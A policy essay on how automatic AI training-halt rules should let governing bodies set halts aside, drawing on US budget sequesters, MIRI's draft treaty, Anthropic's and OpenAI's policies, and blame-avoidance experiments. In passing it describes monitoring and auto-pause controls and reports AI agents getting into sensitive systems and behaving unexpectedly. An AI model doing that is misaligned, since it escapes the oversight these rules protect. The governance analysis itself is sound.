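# Override and suspension clauses for automatic AI halt rules

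## What an automatic AI halt rule is and why it needs a way out

An automatic AI halt rule stops a training run, or a whole class of AI development, as soon as a condition written in advance comes true, without anyone having to decide to stop it. A training run is the long computation on specialized chips that turns data into an AI model. The condition is the *automatic trigger*, and the stop that follows is the *halt*. Much of the difficulty in writing such a rule is in its *escape clause*, which defines when and how someone may set the halt aside. No international AI halt has yet occurred, so most evidence about escape clauses comes from budgets, sanctions, emergency powers, medicine and spaceflight.

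Suppose a treaty creates a council of 15 members and requires developers to test large models during training for one dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model shows the ability, the training run stops that day. That test result is the *trigger*. The council is the *governing body*, the general term for any council, regulator, legislature or board with the power to set the halt aside. An *override* is a decision that a triggered halt will not apply.

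The *default outcome* is what happens if the council does nothing or cannot agree, and it matters as much as the vote count. Suppose a 15-member council needs ten votes to override a halt. If only nine members want an override, the run stays stopped, so six members can keep a halt in place. If the halt instead lapses after 30 days unless ten members confirm it, the same six members can end it.

The example covers only training, and a halt on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further tuning after the main training run) as activities that authorities may need to restrict.

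Governments have stopped AI systems without an automatic halt rule. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned on July 1. The stop was discretionary, because no condition agreed beforehand obliged officials to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the episode and surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties to stop, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume. Proposals go a little further. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends "tripwire capabilities" that halt development until safeguards are in place, and would have technical teams argue to a board that resuming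 is safe.

### Two ways to be wrong

Perez points out that the red stop button beside an escalator can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. Someone can also press it for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure people. An automatic trigger works even if bystanders do nothing, but it does not prevent needless stops.

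A halt rule can therefore stop safe work or fail to stop dangerous work. Stopping safe work is a *false alarm*, in which the trigger fires although the danger is absent. Dangerous work can continue for two reasons. The test may miss the dangerous ability, in which case no halt begins and the escape clause is irrelevant, or the test may detect it and the council may release the run anyway.

An override reduces needless stops but can also release dangerous runs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trigger fires 100 times and 80 of those are false alarms. With no override, all 100 runs stay stopped, including the 80 safe ones. If a council reviews each case and releases 60 safe runs and, by mistake, 2 dangerous ones, the override is worthwhile only if a released dangerous run does less harm on average than 30 needless stops. If lobbying leads the council to release 75 safe runs and 15 dangerous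 ones, that break-even figure drops to 5. A council that could perfectly distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones would face no trade-off, but it would also have little need for the trigger's test.

### The argument over having any exit

The case against an override is that it undermines the reason for having a rule. *Second-Generation Fiscal Rules* (Eyraud, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) describes budget rules as commitment devices, which a government uses to limit its own choices because it expects to be tempted later. The temptation to continue a training run will be strongest just after the halt is triggered, when the developer has idle chips and a government fears that a rival is catching up. An override returns the decision to the people the rule was meant to bind, at the moment they are least fit to make it. It also does damage before any halt, because a developer who expects to be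 released from the rule has less reason to prepare.

The reply is that people can escape a halt rule even if it has no override clause. Those who find a halt unbearable can repeal the rule, redefine its trigger or ignore it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which bans training above a fixed amount of computation but allows later changes to the threshold. Raising the threshold would release every training run below the new limit, whereas an override can release just one.

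### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

The United States once adopted a budget rule that came close to having no usable exit. The federal deficit for fiscal year 1985 was $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP, and that December Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named for its three Senate sponsors. The law set falling limits on the deficit, from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). Congress and the president had to work out how to meet those limits. If they failed, automatic spending cuts, called a sequester, would make up the difference.

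Schick (1985), in *Explanation of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*, goes through the normal yearly timetable:

- On August 20 the budget offices of the president and of Congress estimated the coming year's deficit, and averaged their figures if they disagreed.
- On August 25 the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, reported the cuts needed. For most years the law tolerated an overshoot of up to $10 billion.
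- On September 1 the president ordered those cuts, with no power to alter them. Half came from defense and half from other programs, mostly by a uniform percentage within each half. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programs were exempt.
- On October 1 the order took effect, and on October 15 it became final. Congress had the weeks in between to pass savings of its own.

The deficit estimate was thus the trigger, and the cuts went ahead by default. They were meant to be unpopular with everyone. Senator Phil Gramm later said the objective was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action."

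In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it let an officer whom Congress could remove direct the president. Congress restored the trigger in September 1987 by giving that officer's role to the president's budget director. The same act raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* records what happened to each year's cuts.

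| Fiscal year | 1985 target ($bn) | 1987 target ($bn) | Automatic cut ($bn) | Outcome | Actual deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 11.7 | Kept in full | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | None | Congress got the estimate under the threshold | about 149 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 20.0 | Canceled after two months | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | None | Estimate just under the threshold | about 153 |
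| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 16.1 | Reduced to 4.55 | 220.4 |

The only cut that survived in full was the one whose maximum size Congress had written into the law. The most damning case is 1990, when Congress shrank the cut because it expected the deficit to come in below the $110 billion threshold. Within weeks, the president's budget office raised its estimate to $122 billion, and the final deficit was nearly double that.

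The deficit target for the 1991 budget was $64 billion, but the October 1990 estimate was $147.3 billion. Meeting the target would have meant cutting defense by 34.7% and other non-exempt programs by 31.6%. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year, $500 billion package of savings. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 in effect replaced the deficit targets, which had held Congress responsible for the state of the economy, with caps on annual appropriations and a requirement that new tax and benefit laws pay for themselves.

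Opponents of any exit can point out that lawmakers "routinely chose to mitigate, override, or delay" the cuts, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*. The law did have an escape clause, which allowed Congress to suspend enforcement in a recession or a period of very low growth, with war as a separate ground. But *Suspension of Budget Enforcement Procedures During Low Economic Growth* (Keith, 2008) found that the economy met the low-growth condition only twice, in 1990–91 and 2001–02. By the time the first suspension resolution reached the Senate, the deficit targets had effectively gone. In the years when the targets were binding, they were out of reach, and Congress rewrote the law because the escape clause did not cover that problem.

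Once the clause became available, the Senate refused all five times to use it. The recorded votes were 2–97, 5–92, 8–88 and 1–99. Keith notes that Congress instead got around the limits case by case, for example by labeling spending an emergency or by ordering the budget director to reset the running tally of costs to zero. One such reset, for 2001, eliminated a $10.5 billion cut. Susan Irving of the US audit office told the Senate in *Budget Process* (2011) that no system of spending caps can succeed without some provision for emergencies, but she also asked how easy it would be to call something an emergency.

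The law still had some value. The Bipartisan Policy Center credits the looming cuts with forcing the 1990 agreement. Eyraud and colleagues, writing when more than 90 countries had fiscal rules, report that such rules can restrain deficits even where governments break them.

The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. Congress was binding itself and could change the law by ordinary legislation, but a 15-member council could not change a treaty that way. An overshot deficit also does slow damage that later budgets can repair, while the damage from a dangerous model might not be slow or repairable. The comparison still shows that politicians who face an automatic consequence they cannot accept find a way out, whether or not the drafters supplied one. That is a reason to write an override, and to make it narrow enough that using it does less damage than moving the threshold. Irving also concludes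 that enforcing an agreement works better than forcing one. A halt rule whose members already agree that the test marks a real danger therefore starts from a stronger position than Congress's 1985 law did.

### Four devices for the escape clause

A *supermajority override* requires more votes than a simple majority. On the 15-member council, a two-thirds rule requires ten votes instead of eight.

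A *time-limited suspension* is an override that ends automatically on a fixed date, after which the halt applies again. The council must decide how long it lasts. If the council let a run continue for 60 days, for example, the run would stop on day 61 without a further vote. The American clause worked the same way. Had Congress suspended enforcement in late 2001, enforcement would have resumed automatically for fiscal year 2004.

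A *sunset* is a date on which a rule or an override lapses unless a *renewal vote* extends it. If an override has a sunset, the halt resumes unless the override's supporters win a renewal vote, but if the halt rule itself has one, the rule's supporters must win the vote to keep it. The 1990 spending caps had a sunset on the rule itself, and Congress extended them twice before letting them expire in 2002.

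A *reason-giving requirement* obliges the governing body to state, and usually publish, its reasons. It does not set voting rules or dates. The duty can require very little. The US Code's *Suspension in event of war or low growth* (2021) prescribes wording in which Congress merely declares that the low-growth conditions exist.

The four devices settle different questions, so one clause can combine them. For example, a clause could let ten members release a named run for 60 days, on published grounds, and require a new vote of ten for any extension. A drafter who uses only one device leaves the other questions to chance or to whoever chairs the meeting.

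Two tests help in judging each device. The first is who gets blamed when things go wrong, since politicians often choose procedures to shift responsibility elsewhere. Joyce (2011) testified that Congress attached the 1985 law to an increase in the debt limit partly to give political cover to members who voted for the increase. With a supermajority, at least ten members share the blame for a bad release, and the six who block a good one are exposed. With a suspension, the members who voted for it answer for what happens during those 60 days, but nobody has to answer for the halt's return. A sunset on the override protects members in the same way, whereas a sunset on the rule ends the whole protection without anyone having to put their name to the decision. Published reasons make it clearest who is responsible, provided they are specific enough to turn out wrong.

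The second test is whether the device makes *routine override* more or less likely, where everyone expects the council to set the halt aside whenever it is triggered. A high vote threshold should make overrides rarer, though it may also push members toward redefining the test that triggers the halt, much as Congress moved its targets. Suspensions probably make overrides more common at first, because 60 days is easier to agree to than a permanent release. Renewal votes can make routine override less likely by giving members a chance to end the suspension, or more likely by getting them used to voting yes. A duty to give reasons makes the first override more work, but the council may be reusing its earlier reasons by the tenth.

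## What existing AI halt rules say about setting a halt aside

Rules that would stop some AI development appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and two bills that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed in Congress. The treaty is the most detailed. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. All of these texts set out what starts a halt, but they are much less specific about who can set one aside, by what vote, for how long and on what grounds.

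### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic performed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would need about two years to reach 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have exceeded the limit.

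An Executive Council governs the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body below it does the daily work, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. The Council decides by consensus, and each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body.

The draft has two ways to stop a run that is already under way. If a country discovers a run above the limit, it must halt the run, which can resume only with the technical body's approval. This comes close to an automatic trigger, since nobody has to decide that the run is dangerous. For runs within the limit, the technical body has discretion to order a pause if monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behavior, and the pause lasts until the body considers the run safe.

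Neither provision includes a deadline, a standard of evidence or a duty to publish reasons. The veto weakens both provisions. A pause order is a decision of the technical body, so on a literal reading either Council member can cancel it alone, including the one whose own company wants to continue. If the technical body paused a run in California, the US government could veto the pause the same afternoon without explanation, and China could do the same for a run in Shenzhen.

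Scher and colleagues accept the veto because no agreement would be viable without both countries and the technical body can still act fast, subject to a later veto. They are probably right that neither country would join without a veto. But the draft could let a country block new limits without also letting it restart a suspect run.

The Director-General can change the training limits at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. How much those 30 days matter depends on how fast developers can train. The technical body can also authorize carve-outs, which are standing permissions for activities that the treaty would otherwise stop. They can cover safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, including training above the 10^24 limit. Unlike an emergency change,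 a carve-out has no expiry date and doesn't need the Council's approval, though any Council member can veto it.

Suppose that in March the Director-General lowers the limit because a new technique has made smaller runs dangerous, and in the same week approves a carve-out for a large medical model. If the Council does nothing, the lower limit lapses in April and the carve-out continues indefinitely. One determined member can defeat either measure, but when members are distracted or would rather not object in public, the draft favors more training.

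Inaction also favors training because a fixed computation limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. The treaty restricts AI research partly to slow this trend. If methods still improve, the Council must keep lowering the limit to keep the rule as strict as it was at the start. Emergency reductions lapse without the Council's approval, and the text is ambiguous about whether ordinary reductions need its approval or only the absence of a veto.

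In an earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the Council for a carve-out. A mid-sized run counts as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't answer within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. The November 2025 draft is stricter about mid-sized runs, which now have to wait for written approval, and looser about carve-outs, which no longer have to wait for a vote.

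The earlier version also has a flaw that anyone drafting an override should avoid. Exempting one medical project takes two thirds of the Council, but raising the training limit for everyone takes only a simple majority, because *Article XIV* treats the limits as part of the definitions and methods that a simple majority can change. On a 15-member council, eight members who failed to win an exemption could raise the limit instead, which would allow that project and many others.

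The main text of that version is harder to amend. A third of the member states must support considering an amendment, and a single negative vote defeats it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Members also meet every three years to review how the treaty is working. The treaty remains in force if the conference reaches no conclusion, so the review is not a sunset clause.

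Neither version settles when the halt as a whole should end. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. One condition they suggest is a many-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). They leave the details open to debate.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic wrote its own halt rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and can rewrite it. Under the version published in September 2023, once a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If its safeguards fell behind, it was to pause training. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly, after consulting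 governments and while making its case publicly as far as possible. It did not require a vote or set a time limit.

Anthropic eventually dropped the pause commitment without relying on that clause. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it states that the goals are not "hard commitments." It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

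Two revisions followed in April 2026. According to Anthropic's log of versions, the first clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. The second gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These powers improve scrutiny but do not let the Trust stop a training run. Anthropic could always pause voluntarily, so the first revision does not replace the old rule, which obliged it to pause even when it might prefer not to.

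Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as models approached the thresholds, but found them slow to act. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels may also be impossible for a single company to implement. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

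Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when safeguards are not ready after finding that the safeguards might be very hard to put in place. One objection is that such a commitment matters only if safeguards turn out to be hard. Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels," so the rule changed before it could require a long pause.

Anthropic's best argument is that one company cannot do alone what safety at those levels requires. That is a good argument for a treaty, but it has much less force against a council that can stop every developer at once. A council would still face the full measurement problem. Its members would be looking at the same ambiguous test results, and some would have a strong interest in a particular answer.

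Anthropic's log shows a similar pattern in two smaller changes, both of which reduced what the rule required at about the time it began to bind. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025 it widened an exception to its ASL-3 security standard, which covers its more capable models. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against, and the new text excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It disclosed all of these changes, and its reason for the longer testing interval is sensible.

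A company can also avoid a halt by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks. That was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, but it leaves a problem for halt rules, because whoever decides whether the threshold has been reached may never need an override.

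### OpenAI's framework and its two pauses

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies dangerous abilities as High or Critical. For the Critical level, the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The text also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

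This clause is the closest thing to a proper override in either company's policy, and its duty to give public reasons is more demanding than anything in MIRI's draft. It does not require a special vote or set an end date. Most overrides correct false alarms, but this one can apply even when OpenAI's model is as dangerous as the tests indicate, on the theory that restraint achieves less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. One careless developer's release could therefore allow every company with a similar clause to loosen its rules.

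In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had reason to stop some of its work because a breach at Hugging Face, an online host for AI models, had involved its systems, and because it determined on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment on smaller runs.

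OpenAI had also stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads individually. Some resumed under new controls, others needed further changes, and safety research had priority in the move to more secure systems. This was a sensible way to lift a halt, because each release covered one piece of work and came with conditions. But the August post does not name any person or committee that decided on the releases or had the power to end the hold on the largest run.

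The same post describes a rule for individual runs. When monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity." The default is therefore to stop, and anyone who wants to continue must prove the alert false, which is the right arrangement for a dangerous run. However, the word "expected" leaves the actual stop to the staff, and the post does not explain who may restart the run. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour before anyone is expected to pause it.

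The company went further in September. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in detail:

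- A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
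- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must immediately begin its plan for pausing all related runs.

A run can therefore continue only if every reviewer at least tolerates it. This is much stricter than requiring a two-thirds vote, although all the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The dissent report requires written reasons and gives an opponent a formal role, whatever the evidence on whether written reasons restrain anyone. 卜 also reports that the leaders in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and that this counts in their performance reviews.

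The automatic pause begins only if nobody acknowledges the alert, so a researcher can prevent it by responding, even before anyone knows whether the alert is true. It protects against inattention, but people still decide whether the run is dangerous, under the 30-minute rule. In November OpenAI described a stronger trigger. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are now trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the hour under the August rule is time for people to notice and decide.

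A second pause was under way when OpenAI published the September guidelines. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported on September 29 that the company had announced a pause in training its latest models, amid growing reports of AI agents getting into sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI decided when to end both pauses, and no outside body had a vote.

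OpenAI is also changing its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that less than three months later the company was rewriting it because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The measures OpenAI has announced so far are stricter than the old ones, and the new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rewrite may therefore make the rules tighter overall. But OpenAI began to replace its halt rule within days of finding that a model might meet the rule's condition.

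OpenAI now wants thresholds that apply to every developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a shared measure, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A week later, on November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits would move as confidence in safety improved. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

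Using perplexity would avoid some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, because a score either passes a threshold or doesn't. But perplexity measures general ability, so the rule would also halt models that have no specific dangerous skill, and these false alarms would increase demand for overrides. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests, which would reduce false alarms but bring back some of the ambiguity. The November proposal names no body to enforce the thresholds or exempt a developer from them. OpenAI expects the thresholds to change, so whoever can change them will in practice be able to override a halt.

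### The Sanders bills

Senator Sanders's two bills would each end a halt when a particular event occurs. One would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is operating. The other would impose a moratorium on data centers until Congress passes legislation on AI.

It is easier to tell whether an event has happened than whether AI has become safe, but neither the opening of a regulator nor the passage of a law shows that the danger has passed. A regulator can open before it has the staff to test any models, and Congress can pass a weak law. A bill's definition of a working regulator or a sufficient law therefore matters a great deal. The same conditions can also prolong a halt needlessly. A president who dislikes regulators could leave the new agency without a head, and safe projects would then wait as long as dangerous ones. As with the deficit limits of 1985, a later Congress could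 remove either halt by ordinary legislation.

### Rewriting the rule as a hidden override

| Rule | What starts the halt | What ends it | Vote to end it | Time limit | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: oversized run | A country discovers a run above the limit | Technical body approves | No Council vote; one member can veto the approval | None | None |
| MIRI draft: pause order | Technical body sees worrying behavior and acts | Technical body considers the run safe, or a Council member vetoes the pause | One member is enough | None | None |
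| MIRI draft: emergency change to the limits | Director-General sees a security risk in waiting | Council does not approve the change | None needed | 30 days | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Not specified | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Senior leaders accept a safety case | Any reviewer can veto | None | Safety case, dissent report and reply |
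| Sanders: development pause | The bill becomes law | A regulator is running | None needed | None | None |

The rules define their triggers with numbers, deadlines and named duties, but several of the ways to set a halt aside depend on one body's opinion. The only fixed time limit applies to an emergency change in the limits, which would normally make the rule stricter. No rule in the table sets an end date for a decision to let a halted run continue.

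One explanation is that people write these rules while thinking about the danger and leave the end of the halt for later. Another is that they have little use for a formal override, because Anthropic and OpenAI can change their policies whenever they choose. Congress had the same power over its own deficit limits, which it raised in 1987.

Rewriting a halt rule can do everything an override does, with less scrutiny. An override concerns a particular run, so outsiders can ask who released it and whether the decision was sound. Those who rewrite a rule give general reasons, such as better definitions or new evidence, even when their real motive is to let one pending run proceed. The rewrite also lasts until someone changes the text again.

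Some rewrites of a halt rule are legitimate corrections. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as guesses that need further study, and a halt rule that nobody could correct would soon stop the wrong things. To tell corrections from evasions, a drafter can apply the old and new text to every run that is under way, halted or planned for the coming year. If the new text would allow any run that the old text would stop, the change is an override for that run and should meet the conditions for an override. For example, it should need at least as many votes, which would close the gap in the earlier version of MIRI's treaty. Looser limits could also apply only to runs that begin some months after the change, so that a developer whose run has just been stopped gains nothing from lobbying for a new definition.

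Both safeguards have a drawback. If a badly designed trigger stops harmless work, a slow amendment process will keep that work stopped for longer. A usable override reduces this delay, because the council can release the harmless runs one at a time while it corrects the rule.

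## Deciding who answers for an override

Council members will release harmless runs and leave dangerous ones stopped only if they can accept the personal consequences, including blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency of voters to respond more strongly to losses than to gains. A politician who takes $100 from one group and gives it to another can therefore expect to lose support overall. Weaver describes several ways politicians avoid blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the decision to somebody else. They will even give up the power to make decisions that could have won them credit.

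### How a trigger protects officials

One way to give up that power is to let a formula decide. For example, many countries index pensions to prices so that pensions rise without a yearly vote. Such rules save work, but Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argues that politicians also adopt automatic triggers to reduce conflict, constrain their successors and avoid blame. He warns that people start fighting over the statistic that sets off the trigger, and that policy can become harmfully rigid.

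In *The Blame Game*, Hood (2011) divides blame avoidance into three kinds of strategy. Officials using presentational strategies manage what they tell the public by arguing that they were right, changing the subject or keeping a low profile. Agency strategies concern who makes the decision. Policy strategies rely on rules and routines that leave officials little to decide, and an automatic halt is one of these. If a test stops a training run and nobody has the power to restart it, a council member can tell the angry developer that the rule required the halt.

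An override clause takes away part of that excuse. The developer can ask each of the 15 members why they did not vote to release the run, so leaving the halt in place becomes a choice too. Members keep some protection, because the halt began without them and they can say that they deferred to the test. Under a ten-vote rule, a member can also point out that nine others would have had to agree. The clause makes the rule less rigid, but losing some of the protection that made the trigger attractive gives members another reason to rewrite the test instead of voting for an override.

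### Four ways a decision can turn out

The council either leaves a halt standing or overrides it, and the danger is either real or absent.

| Council's decision | Danger | Who bears the harm | How visible the harm is | Who takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt left standing | Real | The developer, which loses time and money | The developer's loss is obvious, but nobody sees the disaster that didn't happen | The council, mostly from the developer |
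| Halt left standing | Absent | The developer, and people who would have benefited from the model | The developer's loss is obvious, but other people rarely know what they missed | The council and the trigger's authors, mostly from the developer |
| Halt overridden | Real | The public, possibly in many countries | Potentially very high, though some harm may be slow or hard to trace to one run | The members who voted for release, and the developer |
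| Halt overridden | Absent | Nobody | None | Nobody, though the trigger's authors look overcautious |

The first two rows look almost identical from outside because, once a run has stopped, the public cannot see what the finished model would have done. The developer can therefore call any halt a false alarm, and the council can claim it prevented harm. But events may eventually prove an override wrong.

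A member who cares only about blame will therefore weigh the certain but modest complaints about leaving a halt in place against a small chance of disgrace for overriding it. Let *S* be the blame for leaving the halt in place, *R* the blame for releasing a dangerous run, and *p* the chance that the danger is real. The member's expected blame is *S* if she leaves the halt in place and *pR* if she overrides it, so she prefers to override when *p* is less than *S/R*. Replacing blame with harm in this calculation gives the threshold for *p* below which an override is good for everyone.

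Suppose releasing a dangerous run does 20 times as much harm as stopping a run. The council should then override whenever the chance of danger is below 5%. If members expect 100 times as much blame for a bad release as for a halt, they will override only below 1%, and a run with a 3% chance of danger will stay stopped when it should continue. If the developer's campaigning lowers the blame ratio to four, they will override whenever the chance is below 25%, and a run with a 10% chance of danger will go ahead when it should not.

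Both distortions are plausible. Officials at a safety regulator would tend toward caution, because they would never escape blame for a disaster they had personally allowed. Permissiveness is more likely where a halt hurts a few companies, their investors and the governments that host them. Those groups know what each idle day costs and can organize quickly, while the people the halt protects are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Timing also encourages members to lift a halt, because the developer complains immediately and the harm may come after they have left office. A 15-member council would probably include some members prone to each distortion.

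Blame can also prevent a council from deciding anything. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argues that politics dominated by attacks on opponents tends to end in stalemate. A deadlocked council leaves the default in place, so members who are busy accusing one another will keep both dangerous and harmless runs stopped, or release both if halts lapse by default.

### Experiments on blame

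Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people who delegate a decision also shift the blame for it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to himself and the second player and one point each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

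First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. First players evidently expected this, since 17% delegated when there was no threat of punishment and 56% did when there was. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the punishers did not become harsher toward them.

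Another version let the first player delegate to a die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, against 4.64 if he had chosen unfairly himself. Delegating to a die thus removed about a third of the punishment, compared with about two thirds for delegating to a person. The die is closer to an automatic trigger, because nobody can punish either. Delegating to a technical agency may therefore protect council members from blame better than an automatic rule would. But a trigger, unlike a die, responds to evidence, so "the test found a danger" may be a more persuasive excuse than bad luck.

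The experiment also supports the idea that an override clause returns blame to those who can use it. When the first player chose unfairly, the second player, who could do nothing about it, lost 0.75 points. When the second player chose unfairly, the first player lost 1.31 points. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the first player could have secured the fair split but did not. A council that could have lifted a needless halt is in a similar position.

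People sometimes blame those who have no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) describes an experiment in which an intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players still punished the intermediary more when the first player delegated the choice than when the first player chose directly, and first players who delegated ended up better off. The effect vanished when the intermediary only started a random draw. A testing office with a little discretion, such as a choice between two versions of a test, could thus be blamed for a halt it could not have avoided. Fixing the test procedure in advance would protect its staff.

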